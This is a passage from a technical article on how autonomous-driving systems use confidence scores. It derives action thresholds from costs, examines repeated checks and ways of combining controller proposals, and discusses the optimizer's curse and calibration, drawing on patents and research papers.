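Dividing by the total discards the absolute size of the ratings, so ten votes for the same action give a score of 1 whether the large model rated them all 0.9 or all 0.2. The small model's output is also a prediction of how the large model would have voted. When its prompt included three worked examples, its top choice matched the large model's 88.4% of the time, but this figure measures how well it imitates the large model rather than how safe its choices are. Yao and colleagues' planner keeps every action that scores at least 0.1 and weighs the score against the quality of the trajectory it can find for that action. *LUNA-AD* (2026) describes a similar arrangement.

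There is some evidence that stated confidence has little to do with the reasoning before it. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the image description, the reasoning or the answer in a vision-language model's written output. Replacing the answer barely changed the stated confidence in 58–72% of comparisons. When they hid all the preceding text, the confidence went up.

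Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on a version with extra training from *VL-Calibration* (2026). This method has the model give separate scores for what it sees and how it reasons, then combines them by their harmonic mean, so 0.9 for seeing and 0.5 for reasoning give 0.64. Confidence in this version was even less sensitive, barely changing in 78–89% of the answer swaps. A model's confidence scores can do well on average if it learns which types of question it tends to get right, even if it doesn't check the case in front of it. A driving controller's score could then reflect how hard junctions usually are, regardless of the van at this one. The experiments used small open models and mathematical problems, so larger models may behave differently in traffic.

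## What do thresholds such as 0.95 and 0.5 imply?

Nissan's patent uses 0.95 and 0.5 only to describe levels of confidence. It has no rule that makes the car act at one number or hold back at the other. Other designs do use such numbers as thresholds, so the system acts when the score is above the threshold and waits, falls back or asks for help when it is below. Whether 0.95 is a sensible threshold depends on how harmful a mistake would be. The threshold is easiest to calculate if the score is a true probability $p$ that acting is right, but real scores may not be true probabilities.

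### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose that, compared with waiting, a right action gains $G$ and a wrong one loses $L$. The expected gain from acting is $pG-(1-p)L$, which is positive when

$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

A threshold of 0.5 is therefore right when a mistake loses as much as a success gains, and 0.95 is right when a mistake loses 19 times as much. In the example of the car that may yield, going scores +10 or −1000 and waiting scores −1, so $G$ is 11, $L$ is 999, and the threshold is again 0.989.

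Doctors have long had the same rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) recommends treatment when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. In machine learning, the general principle, stated in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected loss. *Answer or Abstain* (2026), which traces the option of declining to answer back to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970, sets the penalty for an error at $K$ and for an abstention at 1. Answering then has the lower expected penalty when the probability of being correct, $p$, exceeds $1-1/K$, so a threshold of 0.95 corresponds to an error penalty 20 times the abstention penalty.

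A threshold of 0.95 would be too low for the yielding car. After one report of slowing, the belief is 0.949, just below the threshold, so the controller would wait. If the controller had started with a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.70, the belief would be 0.951 and it would go, although going would be worth about −39 and waiting −1.

The formula also needs a probability that doesn't already include the penalties. A softmax of action values includes the −1000 for a crash, so comparing it with 0.989 would count the crash twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of similar double counting in medicine, when the same outcome defines both the disease and the harm.

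### Actions that the car can take back

The patent's two example actions are "proceed" through an intersection and "turn left" by two degrees. A mistake is much more serious with the first, because a car that has entered an intersection in front of another vehicle often has no good way to avoid a collision. At 15 metres a second, a two-degree turn moves the car sideways by only about half a metre each second. A car in the middle of its lane would take more than a second and a half to reach the lane line, and could steer back at any point before then.

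Suppose each action gains 11 points if it is right, and a crash loses 999 more points than waiting. If the car detects a mistake in time, undoing it loses 1 point. The threshold then depends on how often the car detects mistakes too late.

| Chance that the car can't undo a mistake | Average loss $L$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 0.50 |
| 21% | 211 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 999 | 0.989 |

A threshold of 0.5 could be reasonable for starting a gentle merge, while 0.95 could be too low for entering an intersection. The merge threshold should rise as the car nears the lane line, because there is less room to steer back if another car is alongside.

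*Systems and methods for hedging for different gaps in an interaction zone* (2023), a patent on merging, uses a threshold to check whether a car will have a fallback. A self-driving car on a slip road approaches a lane with three vehicles in it, with one gap in front of the second vehicle and another behind it. The car heads for the first gap if it has the right of way, or if it could enter that gap even if the second vehicle accelerated as hard as possible. Otherwise, the system tests whether the car's "ability" to reach the second gap will still exceed a "confidence threshold" when the system next replans, about 100 milliseconds later. The car heads for the first gap if it passes this test and gives up on both gaps if it fails.

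This test mostly compares distances. The system calculates the shortest distance the car could cover before the second vehicle arrives, by braking as hard as its limits allow and then accelerating to a speed that suits the third vehicle. If that is no more than the distance to the merging point, the car can still merge into the second gap. The patent suggests limits of about 2 m/s² for accelerating and 3.5 m/s² for braking. Being able to stop before the merging point also counts as a way out.

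If the car can fall back on a second gap, a wrong guess about the second driver causes a delay instead of a crash. The car can then head for the first gap on fairly weak evidence that the driver will yield. Its approach also shows the driver that it is trying to merge, which may make yielding more likely. But the plan still relies on assumptions about the third vehicle, and if that driver closes the second gap, the car may have no fallback.

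### One wrong decision in twenty

If the scores are true probabilities, one in twenty proposals scored 0.95 is wrong. A wrong "stop" may only keep the car at an empty junction for a few seconds, while a wrong "proceed" may cause a crash.

Wrong "proceed" decisions vary in severity. Suppose that one in a hundred ends in a crash, which is 1,000 worse than waiting, and the rest end in hard braking, which is 5 worse. The average loss is then about 15, and with a gain of 11 the threshold is 0.58. The threshold of 0.989 in the yielding-car example is based on every wrong decision to go causing a crash. A designer has to decide which outcomes count as "wrong" before choosing a threshold.

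Small error rates add up quickly. A car that makes 100 decisions a day, each with a score of exactly 0.95, gets about five wrong a day and 1,825 a year. If one mistake in a hundred led to a crash, it would crash about 18 times a year. Its chance of getting through a day without a mistake is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. A car that uses 0.95 as a threshold should do better, because many of the proposals it accepts will score higher. If the accepted proposals average 0.99, it makes about one mistake a day.

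Much stricter thresholds can still allow many collisions across a fleet. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) studied a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights, with another car and a pedestrian nearby. They calculated the probability that the car could complete the turn without a collision after each action, assuming the best possible driving afterwards, and let a learning controller choose only among actions with a probability above 0.9999.

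A car that makes 20 such turns a day, each with a collision risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, would average 0.73 collisions a year, and a fleet of a thousand such cars would average 730. The controller had no collisions in 10,000 simulated runs, but a controller with exactly a 1 in 10,000 risk would have a 37% chance of the same result. Bouton and colleagues note that more simulations might produce collisions.

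### Checking again and again

A waiting car re-evaluates its decision perhaps ten times a second and starts moving at the first "go". Suppose going would be wrong the whole time, and each check has a 1% chance of producing a false "go". If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false "go" in ten checks is $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. After 100 checks, or ten seconds of waiting, it is 63%.

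Real checks are correlated, because two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene and the same software processes both. If glare hides a cyclist in one image, it probably hides the cyclist in the next. With perfect correlation, ten checks would have the same 1% risk as one. The true risk for ten checks normally lies between 1% and 9.6%, and an engineer has to measure it.

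Medical statisticians face a related problem when they repeatedly analyse the results of a trial that is still running. The analyses each include all the earlier patients, so their results are correlated. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often at least one analysis would wrongly find a difference between two equally good treatments, if each analysis alone had a 5% chance of doing so.

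| Number of analyses | If they were independent | On accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

Correlation slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. Pocock's remedy is a stricter limit for each analysis. For ten analyses, a limit of 1.06% on each keeps the overall error at 5%. The organisers must decide in advance how many analyses to make, which is harder for a car because the length of its wait is unknown.

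Correlated errors also make repeated confirmation less useful. A designer might require three "go" results in a row. If each has an independent 1% chance of being false, all three will be false one time in a million. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 1%.

Repeated checking does much less harm if the controller updates a sound belief using all the evidence so far. In the yielding-car example, suppose the other driver won't yield. Nine in ten reports will show the car not slowing, and each of these divides the odds of yielding by 4.5. The chance that the belief ever reaches 0.989 is about 1.4%, however long the controller watches. This assumes, as the example does, that the reports are independent and the driver's intention is fixed. Repeated checking is more dangerous when software computes each score from the latest images alone, or treats ten views of the same glare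 as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Risk also builds up during a manoeuvre. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes that limiting the probability of a violation at each instant doesn't limit it over the whole trajectory. Adding up the probabilities at each time step is a common solution, but *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) explains that large steps underestimate the risk, while very small ones count the same collision several times.

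*Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) instead sets a risk limit for the whole plan and divides it among the points along the path. A total of 1% over ten points allows an average of 0.1% at each, and the planner can move unused allowance from easy points to difficult ones.

### The value of waiting

The formula uses waiting as the point of comparison, but waiting has its own drawbacks and benefits. *Autonomous Driving is Hard* (Bin Firoz, 2025), a blog post from the University of York, gives the example of turning right at a junction with oncoming vehicles, which in Britain means crossing their path. The post presents this as a trade-off between performance, which suffers if the car waits longer, and safety, which the turn puts at risk. Waiting can also be unsafe. The post mentions self-driving cars that have brought cities to a halt and impeded emergency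 services. A car that stops partway through a turn may also be hit from behind.

We can add these effects to the yielding-car example. If going is still worth +10 or −1000 and waiting is worth $W$, the threshold is $(W+1000)/1010$.

| What waiting involves | Value of waiting $W$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A short delay | −1 | 0.989 |
| A short delay and a 0.5% chance of an equally bad crash from behind | −6 | 0.984 |
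| A short delay and another sensor report | +6.1 | 0.996 |
| Being stranded in the junction when the lights change, if that is worth −200 | −200 | 0.792 |

In the third row, the value of waiting for a third report, calculated earlier, raises the threshold above the current belief of 0.993. Information has this value only if it can change the decision. If a parked van blocks the view, creeping forward might reveal something useful when sitting still may not.

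In the last row, the car should go at a much lower probability because waiting has become dangerous. A fixed threshold of 0.989 would keep it in the middle of the junction. Ideally, the controller would have waited outside the junction until its exit was clear, because waiting there carried little risk.

A moving car also has limited time to decide to wait. At 15 metres a second, braking at 4 m/s², it needs about 28 metres to stop. Once it is closer than that to the junction, it cannot stop before entering and must either drive through or stop partway across.

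### How published designs choose their numbers

Several designs set the threshold by judgement. In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model interprets what people intend to do and states its confidence in that interpretation. If the confidence is below a threshold (the paper suggests 0.7), the system labels the intent "weak" and keeps it out of the main decision. The paper calls 0.7 a "practical balance" because a lower threshold would let in unreliable interpretations and a higher one would make the car too cautious. The same argument would support 0.6 or 0.8 equally well. If an accepted interpretation led directly to an action, 0.7 would imply that a mistake does only about 2.3 times as much harm as a success does good.

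A threshold's meaning also depends on its purpose. Yao and colleagues use a "tunable" threshold of 0.1 in their planner. Such a low value is less alarming than it looks, because the planner uses it only to select which actions stay under consideration.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) calls its minimum probability of success a "user defined parameter". The designers also chose the 0.9999 in the left-turn study. Bouton and colleagues describe such a threshold as an acceptable level of risk, and suggest making it stricter to allow for errors in their model. They don't derive it from losses and gains, though by the formula 0.9999 would imply a loss 9,999 times as large as the gain.

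They had a practical reason for keeping safety separate from the reward. They also trained ordinary controllers with a reward of 1 for completing the turn and a penalty of 1 to 5 for a collision. With a penalty of 5, the car never moved. If standing still is worth nothing, the formula implies that such a car should go whenever its chance of success exceeds 0.83, so the training evidently didn't find the best behaviour for those rewards. With the 0.9999 limit, the controller needed a reward only for speed. In the runs with both a car and a pedestrian, this controller took about 28 time steps and had no collisions, while the ordinary controller took 22 and collided in 0.96% of runs.

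The patent filing *Lateral Gap Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* sets the sideways gap to an object using a chosen percentage of the expected rate of interactions with objects. The gap also depends on rain and whether the area is urban. This threshold is a distance, not a confidence score, but it is at least based on something engineers can measure on the road.

Medicine also has unexplained thresholds. Many medical guidelines call a 30% risk of another blood clot high and a 3% risk low, and Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear where these numbers came from. They also note that doctors have rarely used the cost-based formula, because its thresholds often seemed implausibly far from those used in practice.

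*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing a threshold from recorded cases, which works even if the score isn't a probability. For each possible threshold, the engineer counts how often the robot would act wrongly and how often it would defer to a fallback, weights each count by how bad that outcome is, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. The paper tried weighting a wrong action from 0.5 to 20 times as heavily as a deferral. The best policy was to accept every prediction at low ratios and to defer often at 20. With true probabilities, a ratio of 20 would give a threshold of 0.95.

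Their experiments also suggest that the threshold deserves more attention than how the score is computed. On a test of recognising people's activities from first-person video, acting on only the most confident 10% of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. Replacing one standard uncertainty measure with another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In a simple robot simulation based on the same predictions, the collision rate rose from 7% to 35% as a looser threshold let the robot act more often.

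The procedure assigns the same penalty to every deferral and assumes that the fallback never fails. When Gaus and colleagues replaced a safe wait with driving straight ahead in simulation, penalties and collisions both rose substantially.

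## What happens when controllers propose different actions?

When several controllers are running at once, the executor has to turn their proposals into one action. Nissan's patent lists four ways to do so:

- take the proposal with the highest confidence score;
- take the proposal least likely to result in a collision;
- combine proposals that don't conflict;
- use a machine-learning algorithm to choose when proposals differ.

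The patent offers these as alternatives and doesn't compare them. The collision rule needs a collision probability that covers every road user, but a pedestrian controller may estimate only the risk from its pedestrian. The rule also favours standing still, as does any choice based only on safety.

The patent gives an example of combining "proceed" with "turn left by two degrees", so that the car veers left as it crosses the intersection. The intersection controller assessed the original path and the lane-change controller assessed the merge, so unless something checks the combined path, the car follows a route that no controller has assessed.

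A learned rule needs training cases in which controllers disagreed and someone knows which action was better. Road data show only what happened after the action the car took, so most of these cases would have to come from simulation.

### Ranking scores from different controllers

Suppose the intersection controller proposes "proceed" with a score of 0.96, and the pedestrian controller proposes "stop" with a score of 0.70. An executor that picks the highest-scoring action will proceed.

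Suppose also that both scores are accurate probabilities, so there is a 0.96 chance that the cross traffic stays out of the way and a 0.70 chance that the pedestrian steps into the road. If these are independent, the chance that the whole route is clear is 0.96 × 0.30, or about 0.29. The executor has picked an action with a 71% chance of a conflict, based on a score in the patent's band for very high confidence.

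Neither controller has made a mistake. The 0.96 contains no information about the pedestrian, so it can't outweigh the 0.70. Proceeding would be unsafe even if the score for "stop" were much lower. If the pedestrian had only a 5% chance of stepping out, the route would be clear with probability 0.91, well below the threshold of 0.989 in the yielding-car example.

The comparison makes even less sense if one score is a softmax of action values and the other is a share of simulated futures. An engineer could rescale both to the same range, but they would still measure different things.

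Using ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of scale, because any transformation that preserves the order of a model's scores leaves its ranks unchanged. Liu and colleagues use ranks to combine predictions from different models in D-JEPA, a system for choosing among candidate actions, where each model ranks the same candidates. But ranks don't show how much better one action is than another. If the intersection controller ranks the actions "proceed", "advance", "stop" and the pedestrian controller ranks them in reverse, adding the ranks gives a three-way tie, even if proceeding would save two seconds but risk a pedestrian's life.

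Action values retain information about how much is at stake in each choice. *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, 2018) uses utility fusion to plan routes through streets where some road users are hidden. Utility fusion calculates the value of each action for one road user at a time and then combines the values, usually by adding them or taking the lowest.

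Both ways of combining values can fail. The table uses the rewards from the yielding-car example (+10 for a clear run, −1000 for a crash, −1 for waiting) and ten road users who behave independently.

| Risk from the ten road users | Adding the values | Taking the lowest value | Value for the whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| One has a 10% chance of causing a crash, the others none | go −1, wait −10: go | go −91, wait −1: wait | go −91, wait −1: wait |
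| Each has a 0.9% chance of causing a crash | go +9, wait −10: go | go +0.9, wait −1: go | go −77, wait −1: wait |

Adding the values counts the reward for a single crossing ten times, so the values for nine harmless pedestrians can outweigh the value for a dangerous one. Taking the lowest value avoids this but ignores how small risks add up. In the second row, all ten controllers propose going, so a rule for settling disagreements would never apply, but going is wrong because the total risk is 8.6%. The executor needs to count the crossing and the delay once and combine only the risks.

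Fusion also requires every controller to use the same units. Dividing all of the pedestrian controller's rewards by 100 wouldn't change what it proposes, but would almost remove its influence on a sum. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that systems that add up rewards perform worse when their modules use reward scales that aren't comparable, so engineers may have to modify separately written modules before combining them. The paper proposes a separate learning algorithm that chooses between the modules' commands.

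### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Even on a common scale, picking the highest score introduces a bias. Suppose three proposals each have a true reliability of 0.80, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. Any one score is right on average. But the executor tends to pick the proposal whose error happens to be most flattering, and the expected top score is

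$$0.80+0.10\times\frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 0.885.$$

| Equally good proposals | Expected top score | Chance that the top score exceeds 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.856 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.885 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.954 | 50% |

(Normal errors can push a score above 1. Capping the scores at 1 would lower the 0.954 to about 0.946 and the other averages by less.)

With ten proposals, the winner has an even chance of scoring in the very high band, although its true reliability is only 0.80. The bias can also be introduced twice, if each controller forwards its highest-scoring candidate and the executor then picks the highest-scoring of those.

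*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens whenever people choose the option with the highest estimated value. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) isolates the effect using options with equal true averages, where the whole bias comes from selection. When scores are running totals of evidence, the first quarter of the observations produces half of the bias.

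The bias is smaller when one proposal is clearly better, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their original figures. If two proposals both have a reliability of 0.80 and the errors are the same as before, the winner's score is too high by 0.056 on average. If their reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.60, it is too high by only 0.006, because errors seldom change which one wins. Errors that all the scores share don't affect the choice, though they can make every score wrong.

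Choosing the proposal with the highest score also favours controllers with erratic scores. Suppose one controller's proposal has a reliability of 0.80 and its score has a typical error of 0.02, while another's has a reliability of 0.75 and a typical score error of 0.20. The less reliable proposal will be chosen about 40% of the time.

The standard remedy is to pull each score towards the average for proposals of its kind, and to pull noisy scores further. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post on the history of the idea, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar article a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes this kind of adjustment. In the simplest normal model, the adjusted score is

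$$\mu+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(c-\mu),$$

where $c$ is the reported score, $\mu$ is the average reliability, $\sigma_q$ is how much true reliability varies between proposals, and $\sigma_e$ is the typical error in the score. Take an average of 0.80 and a $\sigma_q$ of 0.05. A score of 0.96 with an error of 0.10 becomes 0.83, while a score of 0.90 with an error of 0.02 becomes 0.89, so the adjustment reverses the ranking.

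To use the formula, an engineer needs test data showing how far off each controller's scores tend to be. The adjustment also doesn't help when the controllers' scores measure different things.

### Stopping when any controller proposes it

MODIA, the architecture that Wray and colleagues tested at intersections, avoids these problems by not using confidence scores. Its executor uses a rule called the lexicographic executor action function, which ranks the actions in a fixed order of preference. "Stop" ranks above "go", so one "stop" overrides any number of "go" proposals. In the earlier example, the car would stop for the pedestrian whatever the two scores were.

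Wray and colleagues relate this rule to minimising regret, the value lost by not taking the best action. For controller $i$ with belief $b_i$, the regret of action $a$ is

$$r_i(a)=\max_{a'}Q_i(b_i,a')-Q_i(b_i,a).$$

A controller's own proposal therefore has zero regret. If some controllers propose "go" and others propose "stop", either action leaves some controllers with regret. Stopping minimises the largest regret at that step if

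$$\max_{i\,\in\,\text{go}} r_i(\text{stop})\;\le\;\max_{j\,\in\,\text{stop}} r_j(\text{go}),$$

where the left side covers the controllers that proposed "go" and the right side those that proposed "stop". In words, the worst loss from stopping unnecessarily must be no greater than the worst loss from going when the car should have stopped.

This usually holds in traffic, because a crash is much worse than a delay. With the yielding-car rewards, stopping unnecessarily loses at most 11, while going when a pedestrian has a 70% chance of stepping out loses 696.

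The condition can fail when the case for stopping is weak. Suppose one controller's road user has a 98.5% chance of staying clear. For that controller, going is worth −5.15 and waiting −1, so the regret of going is about 4. A second controller, whose road user is certain to stay clear, has a regret of 11 for stopping. Minimising the largest regret would make the car go, but stopping is still better because the whole crossing is worth −5.15. The second controller's regret is based on a successful crossing because its model leaves out the road user who might prevent one. MODIA's fixed preference gives the better answer here.

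The rule's weakness is that the car may be stopped for a long time at a busy junction. If ten controllers each independently propose stopping 20% of the time, all ten will propose going only 11% of the time. The regret condition doesn't capture this because it treats each step separately, and a series of individually sensible stops can still leave the car stranded. The rule also can't help when many small risks add up but every controller proposes going.

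Wray and colleagues tested MODIA in six scenarios, which are too few to measure how often either problem occurs. Even six successes in six random trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, and designers usually choose test scenarios deliberately rather than at random.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

*Risk aware executor with action set recommendations* (2023), a patent on the same kind of architecture (US 11,635,758), challenges two assumptions behind a preference for "stop": that the word always means the same thing and that stopping is safe.

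In its first example, a car is crossing an intersection. The intersection controller proposes "go", while the lane-change controller proposes "stop", meaning that the car should stop changing lanes. An executor that receives only a list of actions, without their sources, may choose "stop" as the safer one. The car then halts in the middle of the intersection, where a fast vehicle from the side could hit it. A confidence score wouldn't help, since the lane-change controller may be right that the car should stay in its lane.

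Labelling each proposal with its source would fix this misunderstanding. But stopping can be dangerous even when a controller really does mean that the car should stop moving. In another example, the car is partly inside the intersection and a vehicle is approaching fast from the left. The controller for that vehicle proposes "go", so that the car gets out of its way. An oncoming vehicle is equally likely to turn left, turn right or go straight, so the controller for that vehicle proposes "stop". MODIA's preference for "stop" would leave the car in the path of the fast vehicle.

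The patent makes several changes to the executor in response. First, each controller sends the set of all actions it rates as acceptable, instead of a single action, and the executor looks for actions that appear in every set. Suppose one controller's set contains "turn left" and "stop", and another's contains "turn left" and "go". If each sent only its top choice, the executor might receive "stop" and "turn left" and choose "stop". With the full sets, it would find "turn left" in both.

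The same method works for a car driving between two cyclists, one ahead on the right and the other in the lane to the left.

| Controller | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|
| Cyclist on the right | go, pass on the left, advance, stop |
| Cyclist on the left | go, pass on the right, advance, stop |
| Both | go, advance, stop |

If each controller proposed only one action, one might propose passing its cyclist on the left and the other passing its cyclist on the right, and either action could cause a collision. The sets of actions they propose also allow the car to go straight ahead or edge forward. The executor still has to check the width of the gap, because each controller approved "go" only for its own cyclist, and there may be enough room to pass either cyclist but not both at once.

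When the sets have no action in common, the executor can use a default, which the patent suggests should be "stop". In the example of the fast vehicle, the sets are {go} and {stop}, so the default would stop the car in the vehicle's path, which was the original problem. The patent resolves that example by giving some controllers priority over others, so the priorities have to apply before the default.

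The suggested order puts controllers for fast-moving objects first, then controllers whose actions would break a rule, such as driving in the oncoming lane, then all the rest. This gets the car out of the fast vehicle's way, but it could fail if a pedestrian were directly ahead. The pedestrian's controller would be in the lowest group because pedestrians are slow, so its "stop" would lose to the "go" from the fast vehicle's controller. The patent allows other orders, and a better one would depend on how likely and how severe each collision is, not only on speed.

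Finally, the executor can change an action to suit the state of the car. The controllers in this design solve idealised problems in advance, assuming that the sensors, brakes and steering work. If mud covers the left-hand camera, the intersection controller may conclude that the junction is empty and propose "go", perhaps with a very high score. The executor has a separate record that the camera is blocked, so it can change "go" to "advance", which makes the car creep forward for a better view. It can also change "turn right" to "stop" if the steering will no longer turn right. The patent suggests similar checks for damaged tyres, nearby schools and whether a remote operator is available.

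This means the executor also makes decisions. The patent suggests building it as another POMDP, which can account for how an action will affect later ones. That could keep the car from stopping repeatedly, but it brings back some of the complexity that the specialised controllers were meant to remove. The only evidence for the design is a set of worked examples, so it's unclear how well its rules work together in traffic.

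### Weighing confidence against a predicted trajectory

Two designs from 2026 avoid comparing scores between controllers by having one system assess all the candidates. In the planner by Yao and colleagues, the small language model scores ten manoeuvres, such as braking in lane or accelerating into the lane on the left. For each one that passes the threshold of 0.1, the planner finds the best trajectory it can, then picks the trajectory with the highest value of

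$$p(a)\;F_a^{\,0.1}\;G_a^{\,0.3}.$$

Here $p(a)$ is the language model's probability for manoeuvre $a$, $F_a$ measures how closely the trajectory follows the manoeuvre, and $G_a$ measures its general quality, including safety and comfort.

The probability usually dominates because the exponents are small. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.57 for slowing down and 0.43 for cruising, the cruising trajectory would need about 2.6 times the quality to win if both followed their manoeuvres equally well. A manoeuvre with a probability of 0.1 would need about 390 times the quality to beat one with 0.6. But because the terms are multiplied, a trajectory with a quality of zero loses however probable its manoeuvre is.

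Yao and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on nuPlan. A run succeeded if it had no severe failure, such as a collision or leaving the road. On the difficult set, with traffic that didn't react to the car, the planner succeeded in 89.3% of scenarios. The trajectory generator it builds on succeeded in 84.9% without the language model. These percentages are consistent with a set of 272 scenarios, so the difference would be about 12 scenarios. The planner's overall driving score was slightly lower than the generator's, at 76.3 against 77.5.

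These results don't show how much the confidence scores contributed. Yao and colleagues trained five versions of the small model, adding one part of the method at a time. The table gives their success rates. "Reactive" means that other vehicles respond to the car.

| Version | Difficult | Difficult, reactive | Ordinary | Ordinary, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision from the large model | 85.7% | 85.7% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
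| Adds ten votes | 87.1% | 86.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Adds confidence ratings | 86.8% | 88.2% | 96.6% | 95.4% |
| Trains on the full set of probabilities | 87.5% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| Adds a written summary of the reasoning | 89.3% | 89.7% | 96.9% | 96.2% |

Together, the confidence ratings and full probabilities raised success by 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points on the difficult sets and had mixed effects on the ordinary ones. The written summary, which the small model also learned to produce, added 1.8 and 1.1 points on the difficult sets. No version used a different balance between confidence and quality, so the results provide no separate evidence for the exponents.

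D-JEPA, from Liu and colleagues, starts from an existing planner's favourite trajectory and leaves it only for a clearly better one. The planner supplies 32 trajectories with scores $s_i$. D-JEPA compares each trajectory with the favourite, $b$, and calculates

$$U_i=s_i+\alpha\,\delta_i-\lambda\max(v_i-v_b,\,0).$$

The learned correction $\delta_i$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and is zero for the favourite. The last term subtracts a penalty if the predicted risk $v_i$ is higher than the favourite's. This risk covers both collisions and dangerously short times to collision. The car switches to the best alternative only if that alternative's $U$ exceeds the favourite's by more than a margin $m$.

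For example, suppose the favourite scores 0.90 and an alternative scores 0.88 with a correction of +0.10. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there is no added risk, the alternative's corrected score is 0.93, which beats the favourite by more than the required margin of 0.02. If the alternative's risk is 0.05 higher and $\lambda$ is 0.3, its corrected score falls to 0.915. The car then keeps the favourite because the alternative leads by only 0.015.

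The margin gives some protection against the bias from choosing the highest score. Suppose all 31 alternatives are exactly as good as the favourite, and their corrected scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. With no margin, at least one alternative will almost certainly appear better, and with a margin of 0.02 this still happens about half the time. The right margin depends on the number of candidates as well as the errors. Liu and colleagues considered margins of 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

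In seven difficult driving scenes, D-JEPA raised the average score from 57.4 to 95.3 out of 100. The improvement is large, but the sample is small and came from only three recordings. Some scenes may be near repeats, because in two pairs both scenes had the same scores as each other before and after the change. The original planner also had much room to improve, since it chose poorly in these scenes although each had a trajectory that would have scored 100. Ordinary traffic would be a better test of how often D-JEPA replaces a good trajectory with a worse one.

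The robot experiments in the same paper give some idea of that risk. In 256 trials of the pushing task, another version of D-JEPA succeeded in 37 where one of the original models failed, and failed in nine where that model succeeded. In 512 simulated trials with two-armed robots, the original system succeeded 61.7% of the time and D-JEPA 76.8%. Without the rule that keeps a good original action, D-JEPA's success rate fell to 71.5%. A simpler alternative that used a single confidence number to decide when to switch succeeded 66.2% of the time.

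## What does it mean for a confidence score to be calibrated?

The thresholds worked out earlier, such as 0.989 for the yielding car, assume that a score is a true probability, so that about 90% of the proposals scored 0.9 turn out correct. A score with this property is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\text{correct}\mid S=s)=s\quad\text{for every } s \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

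where $S$ is the score. The condition is about groups of proposals. One wrong proposal with a score of 0.9 is no evidence against it, but thirty wrong proposals out of a hundred would be.

Calibration has looser and stricter versions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call the condition above "moderate" calibration. "Mean" calibration requires only that the average score match the overall success rate, so scores that are too high at some junctions can offset scores that are too low at others. "Strong" calibration requires the right probability for every combination of inputs, such as each mix of weather, road layout and traffic. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration unachievable in practice.

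### What counts as a correct proposal

All of these conditions require a definition of "correct". In the yielding-car example, the calibrated score for "wait" after one report of slowing is 1 if "correct" means "no collision", but 0.051 if it means "the better choice in hindsight".

Defining a correct action as one followed by no collision requires a time limit and a rule about fault. Li and colleagues tested their planner on 85 simulated routes and recorded 31 collisions with other road users. In 10 of them the other road user was behind the car, and in another 9 the car was almost stationary. Only 12 involved a moving car and someone who wasn't behind it, so the planner made either 31 mistakes or 12, depending on the definition. In one type of scenario in that benchmark, a pedestrian runs up behind the car and reaches it if it slows down, so counting every collision as a mistake would make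 slowing down "wrong".

Agreement with a human driver is a much easier label to collect, because any recording of human driving supplies it. However, it also marks sensible alternatives as mistakes, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared seven planners by their distance from the recorded human path and by how well they drove in a simulator that responds to the car. They found no significant correlation, and the planner closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score. *ContinualDrive* (2026) describes 12 updates to one planner that all made it drive worse in simulation, although six brought it closer to the recorded paths. Both studies measured distances between trajectories, and neither tested agreement on a coarse action such as "stop",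 which may be a better guide.

Test drivers supply a third possible label whenever they take over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what would have happened if the drivers had left the software in control. In more than 99.9% of cases, the simulated car made no contact with anything. A takeover on its own is therefore very weak evidence of a dangerous proposal. The figure doesn't mean that the drivers were overcautious, because few of these takeovers had anything to do with safety. The label also depends on the driver, since a nervous one would take over more often and lower the measured success rate of the same software.

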